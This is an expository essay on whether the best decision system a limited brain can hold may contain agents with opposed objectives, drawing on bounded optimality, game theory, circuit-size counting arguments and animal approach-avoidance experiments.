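# When the best brain with limited computing power contains conflicting agents

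## Why is inner conflict a puzzle for a mind shaped for one purpose?

Inner conflict is opposition between parts of a single mind. Philosophers and psychologists have long discussed it, and biologists, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of it. In these models, a brain contains several agents, which are parts whose behaviour can be described as pursuing their own objectives. Such conflict is puzzling in biology because natural selection acts on the whole animal, according to how well it survives and reproduces, and it is hard to see why this would leave the animal with parts that work against each other. A decision system, such as a brain or an electronic circuit, takes in information about a situation and produces an action. Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger (2006) showed mathematically in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that a decision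 system with a single purpose can contain conflicting agents even when it is as good as its limited resources permit.

### Food on one side, danger on the other

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, let mice walk one at a time along a narrow arena toward a reward at the far end. As a mouse came close to the reward, a dark disc expanded overhead like a diving bird of prey. In 3,862 trials with 140 mice, the most common reaction, at 43.2%, was to stop, assess the threat and then run. The mice carried on without responding in 39.2% of trials, bolted at once in 11.8% and froze in 5.8%. Once the mice had got used to the disc, a sweeter reward made them less defensive if the disc was faint but more likely to bolt if it was dark.

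*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fruit flies faced a similar choice. To reach food, they had to cross a zone that gave 75-volt shocks. About 70% of flies that had gone a day without eating crossed it during the five-minute test. Few fed flies did, and starved flies also held back if they couldn't smell food. In the wild, hungry vicuñas will sometimes expose themselves to pumas to get a meal, according to The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* The neuroscientist Henning Fenselau says in the article that how the brain balances such needs is "still a huge question".

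We can naturally read the mouse's pause as a conflict between a part that pursues food and a part that pursues safety. This conflict seems wasteful because it takes time and energy, and an animal whose parts all agreed could presumably reach the same decision sooner. Livnat and Pippenger note that internal conflict appears maladaptive compared with a seamless decision process. One could escape the puzzle by supposing that selection acts on more than the whole animal, as Trivers does in *Genetic conflict within the individual*, where the opposed interests belong to the animal's genes. The harder puzzle is why conflict would exist in an animal that selection acts on only as a whole.

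### What a system without limits would do

The argument that a well-designed mind has no use for conflict relies on utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility is simply money, the expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to zero, so a rational gambler prefers the first version.

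Fitness is the outcome that counts for an animal, and food and danger both affect it. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes one of the ways ecologists combine the two, a rule from Gilliam and Fraser that an animal should forage where the ratio of mortality to feeding rate is lowest. Suppose open water gives a small fish 10 units of food an hour at a risk of death of 4 in a million, while the shallows give 5 units at a risk of 1 in a million. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.2 per million, so the fish should stay in the shallows. Young bluegill sunfish do move to shallows that are safer but have less food to avoid largemouth bass.

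Now imagine a decision system with unlimited computing power. Write *s* for a situation as the system perceives it, *a* for an action and *U* for utility. The system can work out the expected utility of every action in *s* and take the best one:

$$a^*(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; E[U \mid s, a]$$

Here "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The system makes this choice in every situation it meets. Suppose we add a part that has its own objective and favors a different action. If that part changes what the animal does, the new action has at best the same expected utility, and otherwise the part has achieved nothing. An unlimited system therefore has no reason to contain conflicting parts, and an evolutionary explanation of conflict needs such a reason. This doesn't quite prove that the system must be free of conflict, because a conflict that had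 no effect on behavior would do no harm when resources are unlimited.

Missing information does not give a mind shaped for one purpose a reason to have inner conflict. A prey animal often cannot tell whether a predator is there, and fleeing takes time and energy. *How should prey animals respond to uncertain threats?* (2011) computes the best escape policy in this situation. An animal that follows the policy will sometimes flee when there is no predator, even though it has no inner conflict.

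A hard trade-off also doesn't require opposed parts, even if the behaviour looks like a struggle. In the model of *Fatness and fitness*, an animal forages while its energy reserves are below a threshold and rests while they are above it. More danger during foraging lowers the threshold. If travel between the feeding place and the resting place is also dangerous, there are two thresholds, and the animal alternates between long bouts of feeding and long bouts of rest. A single policy produces all of this behaviour, though an observer could easily mistake it for hunger and fear winning by turns. Li and colleagues model the mouse's decision with one running total of evidence for escape, which rises as the disc grows and leaks away over time. The mouse runs when the total crosses a threshold, so it may pause simply because the total takes time to climb.

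The weak point of the argument is the word "unlimited". The most direct way to build such a system would be a table listing the right action for every situation. Researchers in artificial intelligence once seriously considered planning this way, and Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued against it even on the assumption that filling in the table takes no effort. A table for ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. For thirty facts it has over a billion, and for three hundred it has more rows than the observable universe has atoms. Compression helps only partly, because, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out, a table still grows with its number of entries under the most efficient code.

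Calculating answers on the spot can be just as hopeless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes Christopher Cherniak's example of a person checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency. Those beliefs can be true or false in 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them. Animals have to trade off growth, survival and reproduction in surroundings far messier than a list of beliefs, and *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) notes that this takes a lot of computation.

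### From bounded rationality to bounded optimality

Economists had met the same problem in their models of people. Their standard figure, economic man, knows all the options, foresees the consequences and can solve any optimisation problem. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, which he soon named bounded rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage later gave an example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that shows why it is needed. To comply fully with expected utility theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

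Simon mostly studied satisficing, in which a decision-maker searches until an option meets a preset aspiration level, then stops. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) saw descriptive value in this work but objected that it left the decision-maker's structure fixed. That is a serious gap if we want to know what parts a good brain would have. They also examined the statistician I. J. Good's proposal to maximise expected utility after accounting for the time and computation that deliberation takes. They worried that choosing the best deliberation is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem.

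Their remedy was to stop grading single decisions and to grade whole programs. A machine *M* fixes a set of programs that it can run; call the set $P_M$. Let $V_M(p)$ be the expected utility that program *p* earns on that machine, averaged over the environments that it may face. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs the program

$$p^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{p \in P_M} \; V_M(p)$$

The formula for perfect rationality differs only in taking the maximum over every conceivable mapping from perceptions to actions, including those that no program on *M* could carry out in time. Eric Horvitz had already used the term "bounded optimality" for a similar idea in 1987.

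Chess shows the difference between perfect play and bounded optimality. No program on an ordinary computer can play perfectly under tournament rules, because it would run out of time. But 8 megabytes of memory hold 67,108,864 bits, so there are 2^67,108,864 possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected score, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal, even if nobody can identify it.

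A smaller example from Russell and Subramanian has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Without a deadline, the slowest rule is best. With a deadline at six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second rule. If the deadline instead falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest rule, run alone, has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average, while the five-second rule is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The time limit lowers the score and also changes which rule is best. Since a limit can change what the best system contains, an argument about unlimited systems doesn't settle whether the best limited system has opposed parts.

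### Circuits and games

A personal computer is a poor machine for working out what those parts might be, as its programs are too many and too various. Circuits are easier. A circuit is a network of gates, and each gate computes one output from a few inputs: an AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Three gates are enough for a cartoon of the fly in the shock experiment:

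avoid = shock AND NOT (hungry AND food smell)

The three inputs can combine in eight ways, and the circuit gets all eight right. No circuit limited to two gates of these kinds gets more than seven right. One such circuit always avoids the shock, so a starving fly never reaches food that it can smell. Another ignores the shock whenever the fly is hungry, so the fly takes shocks where there is nothing to eat. Which is better depends on how often each situation comes up and how much harm each error does. Either fly will repeat its error every time the situation comes up, because its circuit is one gate short. In *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, Livnat and Pippenger (2008) found such errors in the best limited systems for almost all behavioural tasks.

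No part of this circuit has an objective, so its parts cannot be in conflict. When a system does contain agents, its behaviour depends on how their choices combine. The usual tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both defecting is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0. Both players would do better if they both cooperated, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting alone.

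Limits on computing can change the equilibria. If two unlimited players repeat this game for a fixed number of rounds, they defect throughout in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Scarce computing power can therefore lead to cooperation rather than conflict.

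Finding an equilibrium doesn't prove there is conflict either. Cressman, Krivan and colleagues (2014) treat the decisions of a single foraging predator as a game, and the behaviour that maximises its energy intake is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

### Parts, jobs and objectives

A mind is in conflict only when its parts have opposed objectives. People who talk about a divided mind tend to confuse this with two other claims: that a mind has parts, and that its parts do different jobs.

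In Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman calls the brain "a machine built of conflicting parts" and compares it to a democracy in which every party is sure it knows how to solve the problem. But parties trying to solve the same problem share an objective and differ over the answer, as two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis while both want the patient to recover. The same is true of the specialised subsystems in Scientific American's *Of Two Minds When Making a Decision*, which usually work together smoothly but sometimes reach different conclusions about what to do.

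One part of a brain can suppress another without their objectives conflicting. Bodas and colleagues traced the starved fly's boldness to a chain of cells. Neurons that signal hunger strengthen a second group's response to the smell of food, and this second group suppresses the neurons that drive the fly away from shock. Texas Tech University's *How Fear Impacts Foraging* describes a similar arrangement in frogs. When a predator and a meal appear together, the pathway that detects the predator inhibits the cells that detect bugs. Similarly, a car's brake works against its engine, but both serve the driver. Behavioural scientists call these cases "approach-avoidance conflict" because the animal must risk harm to reach a reward. The term applies whether or not parts of the animal's brain have opposing objectives.

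Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave a clearer example of opposed objectives in *Conflict*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He imagined that a child at play has an agent inside called Builder, which puts up a tower of blocks, and another called Wrecker, which knocks it down. More information would not reconcile them, because no state of the tower satisfies both.

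In their survey of how to design large collections of learning agents, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) provide terms for the difference. A "world utility" rates the history of the whole system, and each agent may also have a private utility. If every private utility equals the world utility, the agents form a team, even if they have different jobs and often reach different conclusions. Agents conflict only if their private utilities differ. Russell and Subramanian's framework allows for this because it treats the utility function as part of the designer's problem, outside the agent, so the best available program need not represent that function internally.

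## How can the best brain of limited size contain conflicting agents?

Livnat and Pippenger's 2006 result applies to decision systems under "natural physiological limitations". They call the conflicting agents "selfish" because each acts on its own objective. An explanation must cover both what makes the parts of a brain conflict and how limited resources could make that conflict worth keeping.

### What counts as conflict

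A part of a brain can have an objective without representing it. Bacteria reach glucose by alternating between swimming straight and tumbling at random. They don't represent this goal, or even the direction they are swimming in. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, still treat reaching glucose as the objective goal of the behaviour, because natural selection shaped it to reach glucose.

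We can describe a group of neurons in the same way. It receives inputs and produces outputs, and we can look for a utility, $u_i$, that its choices maximise given what the other parts do. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the right utility. For instance, every choice would maximise a constant $u_i$. We therefore need some further reason for choosing particular utilities, and a critic can object that the conflict exists only in the description.

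Once each part has a utility, game theory can make the idea of conflict exact. Livnat and Pippenger define it as a relation that one agent, *i*, has to another, *j*. A simple definition of this kind, which should not be read as theirs, is that *i* is in conflict with *j* if there is at least one case in which *i* could do better for itself by changing its choice, and *j* would be worse off as a result. Write $a_i$ for the present choice of *i*, $a_i'$ for the alternative and $a_{-i}$ for the choices of all the other agents. The two conditions are then

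$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(a_i', a_{-i}) < u_j(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet both conditions, because a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains at the other's expense. Members of a team all have the same utility, so none can gain at another's expense, and they can never meet both conditions.

Agents can be in conflict under this definition even when none of them has a reason to change its behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, but each player would gain if the other switched to cooperating, and the one who switched would lose. An observer who saw only their steady behaviour could miss the conflict.

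A conflict can also hurt the agents while helping the system that contains them. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, defecting means confessing, so the suspects' conflict benefits a prosecutor who wants both to confess. Similarly, when part of a brain fails to get what it pursues, natural selection acts against that failure only if it harms the animal.

### Why a limit can protect a conflict

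A designer with unlimited resources can always avoid conflict by giving every part the system-level goal, which makes the parts a team, and building in the joint plan that best serves that goal. This plan is a Nash equilibrium of the team, because any change that was better for one member would also be better for the whole system. A team can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium, where two members would have to change together to do better, but building in the best plan prevents this.

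When computing power is limited, the ideal team, in which every part pursues the goal of the whole animal, may exceed the limit. Each part may have to take account of food, danger and everything else that affects the animal's fitness, while a part with a narrower objective can sometimes manage with fewer inputs and less machinery. The ideal team may score higher than a system of these narrower parts, but bounded optimality compares only systems that fit within the limit. Simpler teams with a shared goal may fit but score lower because they ignore something important. The best system can therefore contain conflict when every way of removing it either breaks the limit or fails to raise the score.

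Animal brains are limited by energy, weight and time. Del Giudice and Crespi point out that every component added to a cognitive system takes energy to build, maintain and run, and that a larger and heavier brain is harder to carry. When one subsystem has to wait for another, their delays add up, so a subsystem that waited for input from all the others before acting might produce the right answer too late.

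Livnat and Pippenger describe a system that contains conflict even though it is already as good as its limits allow. So when an animal seems to be at odds with itself, that is not enough to show that its brain is poorly designed. In a particular animal, the conflict may still arise because evolution has left the brain unfinished or reused old parts.

They claim only that an optimal system "can involve" conflict, not that it must. Proving this takes just one task and one limit for which a system with conflict does at least as well as every other system within the limit. The claim allows for many tasks where the best limited system has no conflict at all, and for ties where a system without conflict gets the same score. Their 2008 work on systematic mistakes takes up the separate question of how often limits affect the best system.

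### From brains to collectives

Livnat and Pippenger conclude more generally that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. A brain is such a collective because its parts survive or die with the animal. The same reasoning could apply to an insect colony whose members succeed or fail only together. If the colony's resources are limited, its best available arrangement may include members with opposing objectives.

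Another explanation biologists give for conflict within a group is that selection also acts on the members or their genes, favouring some at the expense of others. Trivers explains conflict within an individual this way. The 2006 result means that conflict in a colony does not prove such selection, because it could also arise where selection acts on the colony alone. To tell the two explanations apart, a biologist would need other evidence, such as whether some members leave more offspring than others by acting against the colony.

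Conflict may also help a group whose members had different interests to begin with. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* presents a model, drawing on earlier research into how a group of primates establishes its power structure, in which conflicts of interest between members can make their collective result more accurate. The model addresses how groups produce good results despite their members' conflicting interests, so it does not show that a single purpose can give rise to conflict, which is the claim about brains.

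## Does the result hold for most tasks, and does it survive more computing power?

Livnat and Pippenger proved in 2006 that the best limited system can contain conflicting agents, but they didn't show how many tasks this holds for or how tight the limit has to be. A slightly larger brain might have no use for conflict. If the result depended on a rare task and a limit of exactly the right size, it would have little bearing on real animals. In 2008 they answered both questions for systematic mistakes, which are easier to define than conflict.

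### Mistakes in almost every task

A systematic mistake, as Livnat and Pippenger use the term, is an error that is repeatable and predictable within a given organism and does not come from uncertainty or lack of information. Their paper turns this into a mathematical definition. A simpler version, which is not theirs, compares expected utilities. Suppose that a decision system always takes the action $\pi(s)$ when it perceives the situation *s*. It makes a systematic mistake in *s* if

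$$E[U \mid s, \pi(s)] < \max_a \; E[U \mid s, a]$$

Both sides depend only on what the animal perceives, so missing information doesn't count. If running is the best response to a rustle, a deer that runs has made no mistake in this sense, even if the rustle turns out to be the wind. Bad luck doesn't count either, because the system takes the same action every time. But a deer that runs whenever it can see its own fawn making the noise is making a systematic mistake.

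Livnat and Pippenger modelled the brain as a network of many components that stand for neurons. They proved that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-maker makes systematic mistakes. They argue that this result, together with the evidence from behaviour, suggests that the irrational choices of humans and animals are consistent with natural selection, which works under constraints. An animal that repeatedly makes the same error may therefore have the best brain possible within its limits.

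Limited memory can have a similar effect. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes a problem studied by Wilson, in which the world is either good or bad and an agent receives signals about it over many rounds before making one decision. The agent has only *N* memory states, and Wilson worked out the best machine for each *N*. As a simple example, suppose a machine has five states, numbered from −2 to 2. It moves up one state after a good signal and down one after a bad signal, unless it is already at the end of the range in that direction. If it starts at 0, four good signals followed by two bad ones return it to 0, even though two thirds of the signals were good. Wilson's best machines need not work this way, but they must also fit a long history into a few states.

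The economist Yuval Salant used simple machines to model how people choose among many options. According to Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions*, some of these machines make the same mistakes people do. So systematic mistakes are probably not peculiar to one kind of network.

### Why almost no task fits into a small circuit

In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon used a counting argument to prove that some yes-or-no tasks need very large circuits. Livnat and Pippenger cite Shannon's theory of communication and a paper on information theory and the complexity of yes-or-no tasks. The count that follows makes a theorem like theirs easier to believe, but it is an illustration, not their proof.

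Suppose an animal has *n* yes-or-no inputs and must choose between two actions. It can tell apart $2^n$ situations, one for each combination of inputs. A task specifies the right action for each situation, so there are $2^{2^n}$ tasks. Three inputs give 8 situations and 256 tasks, while ten give 1,024 situations and $2^{1024}$ tasks, a number with 309 digits.

Next, we count the circuits. A gate with two inputs has to give an output for four combinations of 0 and 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of gate. (Some of these kinds combine NOT with another operation, so the fly circuit that needed three gates earlier needs only two here.) In a circuit of *s* gates, each of a gate's two wires can come from any of the *n* inputs or *s* gates. That gives at most $16(n+s)^2$ possibilities for each gate, and for the whole circuit at most

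$$\left(16(n+s)^2\right)^s$$

With ten inputs and fifty gates, each gate has 16 × 60² = 57,600 possibilities, so there are 57,600⁵⁰, or about $2^{791}$, possible circuits. This count includes smaller circuits, because we can add idle gates to them. Each circuit performs only one task, so at most one task in $2^{233}$ has a fifty-gate circuit that gets it exactly right. For every other task, even the best circuit gives the wrong answer in at least one situation. That circuit has all ten inputs and involves no chance, so its error is systematic.

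This count overstates how many tasks the circuits can perform, because many circuits perform the same task. *Why AI works* gives the example of two gates that read the same two inputs and pass their results to a third gate. There are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the three gates, but only 16 possible tasks. Beame (2008) points out in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* that renumbering a circuit's gates also leaves its task unchanged. Allowing for renumbering lowers the bound for fifty gates to about $2^{582}$ tasks. Even for eighty gates, the bound is only about $2^{970}$ of the $2^{1024}$ tasks.

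An animal could perhaps live with one wrong answer in 1,024, but for nearly every task, the best fifty-gate circuit gets more than thirty situations wrong. There are fewer than $2^{192}$ ways to pick up to thirty situations out of 1,024, and at most $2^{791}$ fifty-gate circuits. These circuits therefore come within thirty errors of at most $2^{983}$ tasks, which is fewer than one task in a trillion. The animal may not lose much fitness if the situations it gets wrong are rare or the errors are harmless, and the best circuit will make its errors where they reduce fitness least.

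A biologist can reasonably object that animals don't face tasks picked at random. In a counting argument, "almost all" gives every task the same weight, and most tasks are lists of answers with no pattern. In such a task, two situations that differ in one small detail are as likely to call for opposite actions as for the same one. Real tasks have more order. For example, if an animal should flee when it notices at least one of ten signs of danger, nine OR gates are enough to make that decision.

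The counting proof doesn't show which real tasks are hard. *Hard functions* notes that the proof establishes that large circuits are sometimes necessary without constructing a task that needs one. If we picked a task at random, it would almost certainly be hard, but Williams (2016) asks in *Really Hard Functions* how we could tell for sure. So we can't conclude from the count that finding food or choosing a mate is too hard for a particular brain, and would need evidence from the animals themselves.

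### Mistakes without conflict, and conflict without mistakes

Proving that the best brain with limited computing power makes mistakes does not prove that it contains conflicting agents. The two-gate fly from earlier makes a systematic mistake, yet it contains no agents. Wilson's machines do the best they can with limited memory, and we can explain their errors without dividing them into parts with opposed objectives.

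There can also be conflict without mistakes. An animal might have one part whose objective is to eat and another whose objective is to avoid harm. The food part's strongest possible push toward food equals the benefit of the meal, and the safety part's strongest possible push away from danger equals the expected harm. Both parts push as hard as they can and the animal follows the stronger push, so it always makes the right choice. The parts are still in conflict, because if the food part were pushing at half strength, it could sometimes get a meal by pushing harder, and the safety part would be worse off.

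Livnat and Pippenger's 2008 theorem nevertheless supports part of the case for conflict. Conflict can raise the best score only if no conflict-free system within the limit does the task perfectly. The theorem implies that this condition holds for almost all tasks and a wide range of limits, because in those cases even the best system, with or without conflict, makes mistakes.

We still need to show that a system with conflict does better than imperfect systems without it. A simple team, or a single crude rule without agents, might make fewer or less serious mistakes than two conflicting agents. Proving that this is rare would first require a fixed rule for deciding which groups of components are agents and what each agent pursues. The 2008 theorem doesn't need such a rule because mistakes depend only on behaviour.

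With the rule in place, the number of tasks for which conflict is optimal depends on what share of the behaviours possible within the limit can be produced by circuits without conflict. The theorem about mistakes does not determine this share. If it were tiny, circuits without conflict would probably miss the best behaviour for most tasks, as the fifty-gate circuits miss perfect behaviour. If they could produce nearly all of those behaviours, conflict would seldom be needed, however often the best system made mistakes.

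### Raising the limit gate by gate

To get some idea of where conflict could be useful, we can take tasks with ten inputs and gradually allow more gates. A single gate reads two inputs and can do little more than follow one crude rule. Each further gate can connect at most one more input, so any circuit with fewer than nine gates ignores something the animal perceives. A food part and a safety part that each read five inputs need at least four gates each, and a ninth gate has to combine their outputs. Smaller agents could fit into smaller circuits, but at some point the circuit is too small to divide into two agents. The best system then makes many mistakes and has no conflict.

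As the limit rises, the brain can fit parts with narrow objectives, but perhaps not yet parts that each take account of everything that affects the animal. In this range, the 2006 result applies and conflict can be optimal. The range begins at roughly ten gates if the agents share all ten inputs between them. For nearly all tasks it can extend past eighty gates, because the best circuit still makes mistakes at that size.

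The range must end somewhere, because a large enough circuit can do any task perfectly. Lecture notes from Stanford University build such a circuit one input at a time. One subcircuit gives the right answers for situations in which the first input is 1, another gives them for situations in which it is 0, and three gates select between the two. Each subcircuit has one input fewer and is built in the same way. If $s(n)$ is the number of gates for *n* inputs, then

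$$s(n) = 3 + 2\,s(n-1), \qquad s(1) = 1$$

which gives $s(n) = 2 \cdot 2^n - 3$, or 2,045 gates for ten inputs. Williams explains how to save gates by sharing subcircuits. For instance, only 16 tasks are possible with the last two inputs, so the circuit can build each of these once and reuse it. Choosing among them with the other eight inputs takes 255 selectors of three gates each, and the total is 765 + 16 = 781 gates.

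This circuit is a compressed lookup table, and no part of it needs its own objective. With 781 gates, therefore, no ten-input task requires conflict, and many tasks stop requiring it with far fewer gates. The animal that should flee at any of ten signs of danger needs nine gates to behave perfectly. With fewer, it ignores some of the signs, and there is no number of gates at which conflict could help.

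Mistakes disappear from different tasks at different amounts of computing power. Beame proves that tripling the number of gates lets circuits do some tasks perfectly that they couldn't before, until the limit on gates approaches the size at which every task is possible. Williams states a similar theorem.

Perfect behaviour may also require less computing power than perfect behaviour without conflict. Suppose that a circuit with conflicting parts can do a certain task perfectly with 60 gates, while the smallest perfect circuit without conflict has 75. If the limit is from 60 to 74 gates, every optimal system contains conflict and none makes mistakes. A researcher who looked only for mistakes would wrongly conclude that the added computing power had already removed the conflict.

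Conflict doesn't have to decline steadily as the limit on computing power rises. The best score can never fall, because every system that fit before still fits. But the best circuit with forty gates might be a team, and ten more gates might allow a better circuit that contains conflict.

### Tasks that grow with the brain

Enough computing power always removes the need for conflict on a fixed task, but an animal with a larger brain may face a different task. Beame's notes give about $2^n/n$ as the number of gates that most tasks with *n* yes-or-no inputs need when *n* is large. This is roughly 52,000 gates for twenty inputs, 36 million for thirty and 69 million for thirty-one. If an animal's tasks were as patternless as most of these, doubling its brain would let it handle about one more input.

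Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated the evolution of artificial animals that had to predict the next element of repeating strings of 0s and 1s of varying length. The animals could learn a string when it was short relative to their neural capacity. The same capacity was therefore ample for one string and too small for another, so the effect of a capacity limit depends on its size relative to the task.

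Real animals may face similar differences. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, animals came close to rational choice, but the researchers had deliberately kept the tasks simple enough for this to be possible. They expect that in much harder versions logical reasoning would fail and the animals would have to rely on heuristics, simple rules that usually work well enough, but they had not yet tested this.

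Tasks could become harder as brains improve, for several reasons. Sharper senses give an animal more to take into account. An animal that can plan further ahead has more plans to compare. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 three-step plans and 4,096 six-step plans. Its rivals, prey and predators may be getting cleverer too. In each case the animal uses its new computing power on a problem its ancestors did not have, and it may end up as limited as they were.

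An animal with a bigger brain could also keep the same problem and solve it better. If its task is to notice any sign of danger, each additional sign takes only one more OR gate, so doubling the brain leaves many gates to spare. Whether more computing power removes the need for conflict therefore depends on how quickly the animal's tasks get harder, which the theorem doesn't specify.

In an experiment reported in *Choosing Complexity* (2026), subjects chose between a more complex and a less complex task. Those who failed to choose the task with the higher expected payoff tended to pick one that was too complex for them. There was weak evidence that subjects with higher scores on a reasoning test chose more efficiently. This suggests that people can overreach, but a few choices in an experiment provide little evidence about whether better brains evolve to take on harder problems.

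Some tasks are so hard that an agent's computing power would still limit it after any plausible growth. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The computer's speed would have to double 166 times to make up for this.

Russell and Subramanian also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which compares programs as tasks become more complex. A program has this property if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently complex tasks. We can apply the same test to decision systems without conflict. If tripling their components were always enough to match the best system, the advantage of conflict would be equivalent to at most a threefold increase in brain size. If the required factor kept growing as tasks became more complex,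 the advantage of conflict would grow too. Even if tripling were enough, a brain that had tripled in size might still contain conflict, because a system with conflict could perform even better at that size.

More computing power can even bring conflict back. In the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Neyman's simple machines have an essentially cooperative equilibrium, while unlimited players do not. The players in that game have separate payoffs from the start, so it is not a model of a brain that evolved for one purpose. But it shows that agents don't always get along better when they can compute more.

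Finally, adding neurons doesn't give an animal more time to decide. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on why minds might contain several agents, considers an animal that has to fight or flee before it can tell how strong or fast the predator is. It argues that running several agent-like processes in parallel may help when fast action is critical. How much processing a task takes also depends on how the system stores its knowledge. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites work by Eboli in which associative memory and networks of probabilities require different amounts of processing. The number of neurons at which conflict stops being useful could therefore differ between brains.

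### Conflict that is no longer needed

A brain large enough to do its task perfectly without conflict may still contain conflict, because a system with conflicting parts can also do the task perfectly. The animal that follows the stronger of two pushes is an example. If both designs produce the same behaviour and use the same resources, natural selection favours neither.

Selection may preserve the conflict if every component carries a penalty. We can model this by penalizing each component instead of capping the system's size, as *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* does when it lets an agent's utility depend on the complexity of its computation as well as on its payoff. The earlier task requires 60 gates with conflict and 75 without, so the two circuits are equally good under a cap of 100 gates. If each gate uses even a little energy and that energy counts against the circuit,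 the 60-gate circuit is better, and it stays better if the cap rises to a million. Loosening the cap removes the need for conflict only if the penalty for extra components is close to zero.

History can have the same effect. Evolution changes brains that already exist, and may be unable to replace two opposed parts with a team in one step. If only the food part began to take account of danger, while the safety part kept pushing as hard as before, the animal might become too timid and starve. Neither part could then change first, even though the animal would do at least as well once both had changed. In Edge's article on overlapping solutions, Eagleman describes a brain with several ways of dealing with the world. A new solution in such a brain doesn't necessarily remove the old one, and the two may have objectives that suited different stages of the animal's evolution.

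## Are the parts really in conflict, or do they share one goal?

In the best brain that a resource limit allows, no change to a single part could raise the animal's fitness without exceeding the limit. Each part therefore already does what is best for the animal, given what the other parts do. A critic of Livnat and Pippenger can argue from this that the parts share one goal and that the conflict exists only in how we describe them.

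We can state the objection exactly. Let $r_i$ be the rule by which part *i* turns its inputs into outputs, $r_{-i}$ the rules of all the other parts, and *V* the fitness of the whole animal. If the rules $r^*$ make up the best system, then

$$V(r_i^*, r_{-i}^*) \geq V(r_i', r_{-i}^*)$$

for every part and every alternative rule $r_i'$ that keeps the system within its limit. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium among players who all have the utility *V*. Every optimal system therefore has a description as a team, and members of a team can't be in conflict.

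### The same animal described twice

A hypothetical animal has two modules. The food module pushes +1 when food is present, and the danger module pushes −2 when danger is present. Each does nothing otherwise. The animal goes forward if the sum is positive.

| Food | Danger | Sum of pushes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | stay |
| yes | no | +1 | go |
| no | yes | −2 | stay |
| yes | yes | −1 | stay |

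The animal goes only in the second case, so it behaves exactly as if it followed the single rule "food and not danger".

We can describe this as conflict by saying that the food module gains whenever the animal reaches food and the danger module loses whenever the animal walks into danger. When food and danger are both present, a push of +3 from the food module would send the animal forward. The food module would then gain by making the danger module lose, as the definition of conflict requires.

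But suppose that a meal adds 1 unit of fitness and danger subtracts 2. The sum of the pushes is then the fitness that the animal can expect from going, and each module supplies part of that sum. Their opposite signs don't put them in conflict, just as a clerk who records a firm's income isn't in conflict with one who records its expenses. An outside observer can't even tell how large the pushes are, because any positive push toward food produces the same table if the push against danger is at least as strong.

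A single decision-maker can just as easily be modelled as many. *Operant matching as a Nash equilibrium of an intertemporal game* does this for experiments in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options, treating the subject's choices as moves in a game between several selves. The paper uses this game to explain Herrnstein's matching law, the pattern in which subjects typically spread their choices so that every option earns the same average reward per choice. Matching generally earns them less than they could get. For example, one option might pay 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of choices that go to it, while the other always pays 0.25. A subject who follows the matching law picks the first option 75% of the time and earns 0.25 on average, but picking it 37.5% of the time would earn 0.39.

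In that case, the extra selves at least help explain why the subject gets too little, since each takes whatever gives more at the moment and leaves the others worse off. We have no such clue for the best brain with limited computing power, because it has no avoidable waste to explain.

### What happens when one part changes

Removing the danger module would not settle whether the parts are in conflict or share one goal. The animal would then walk into danger whenever food was present, but it would do the same if we deleted "and not danger" from a single rule.

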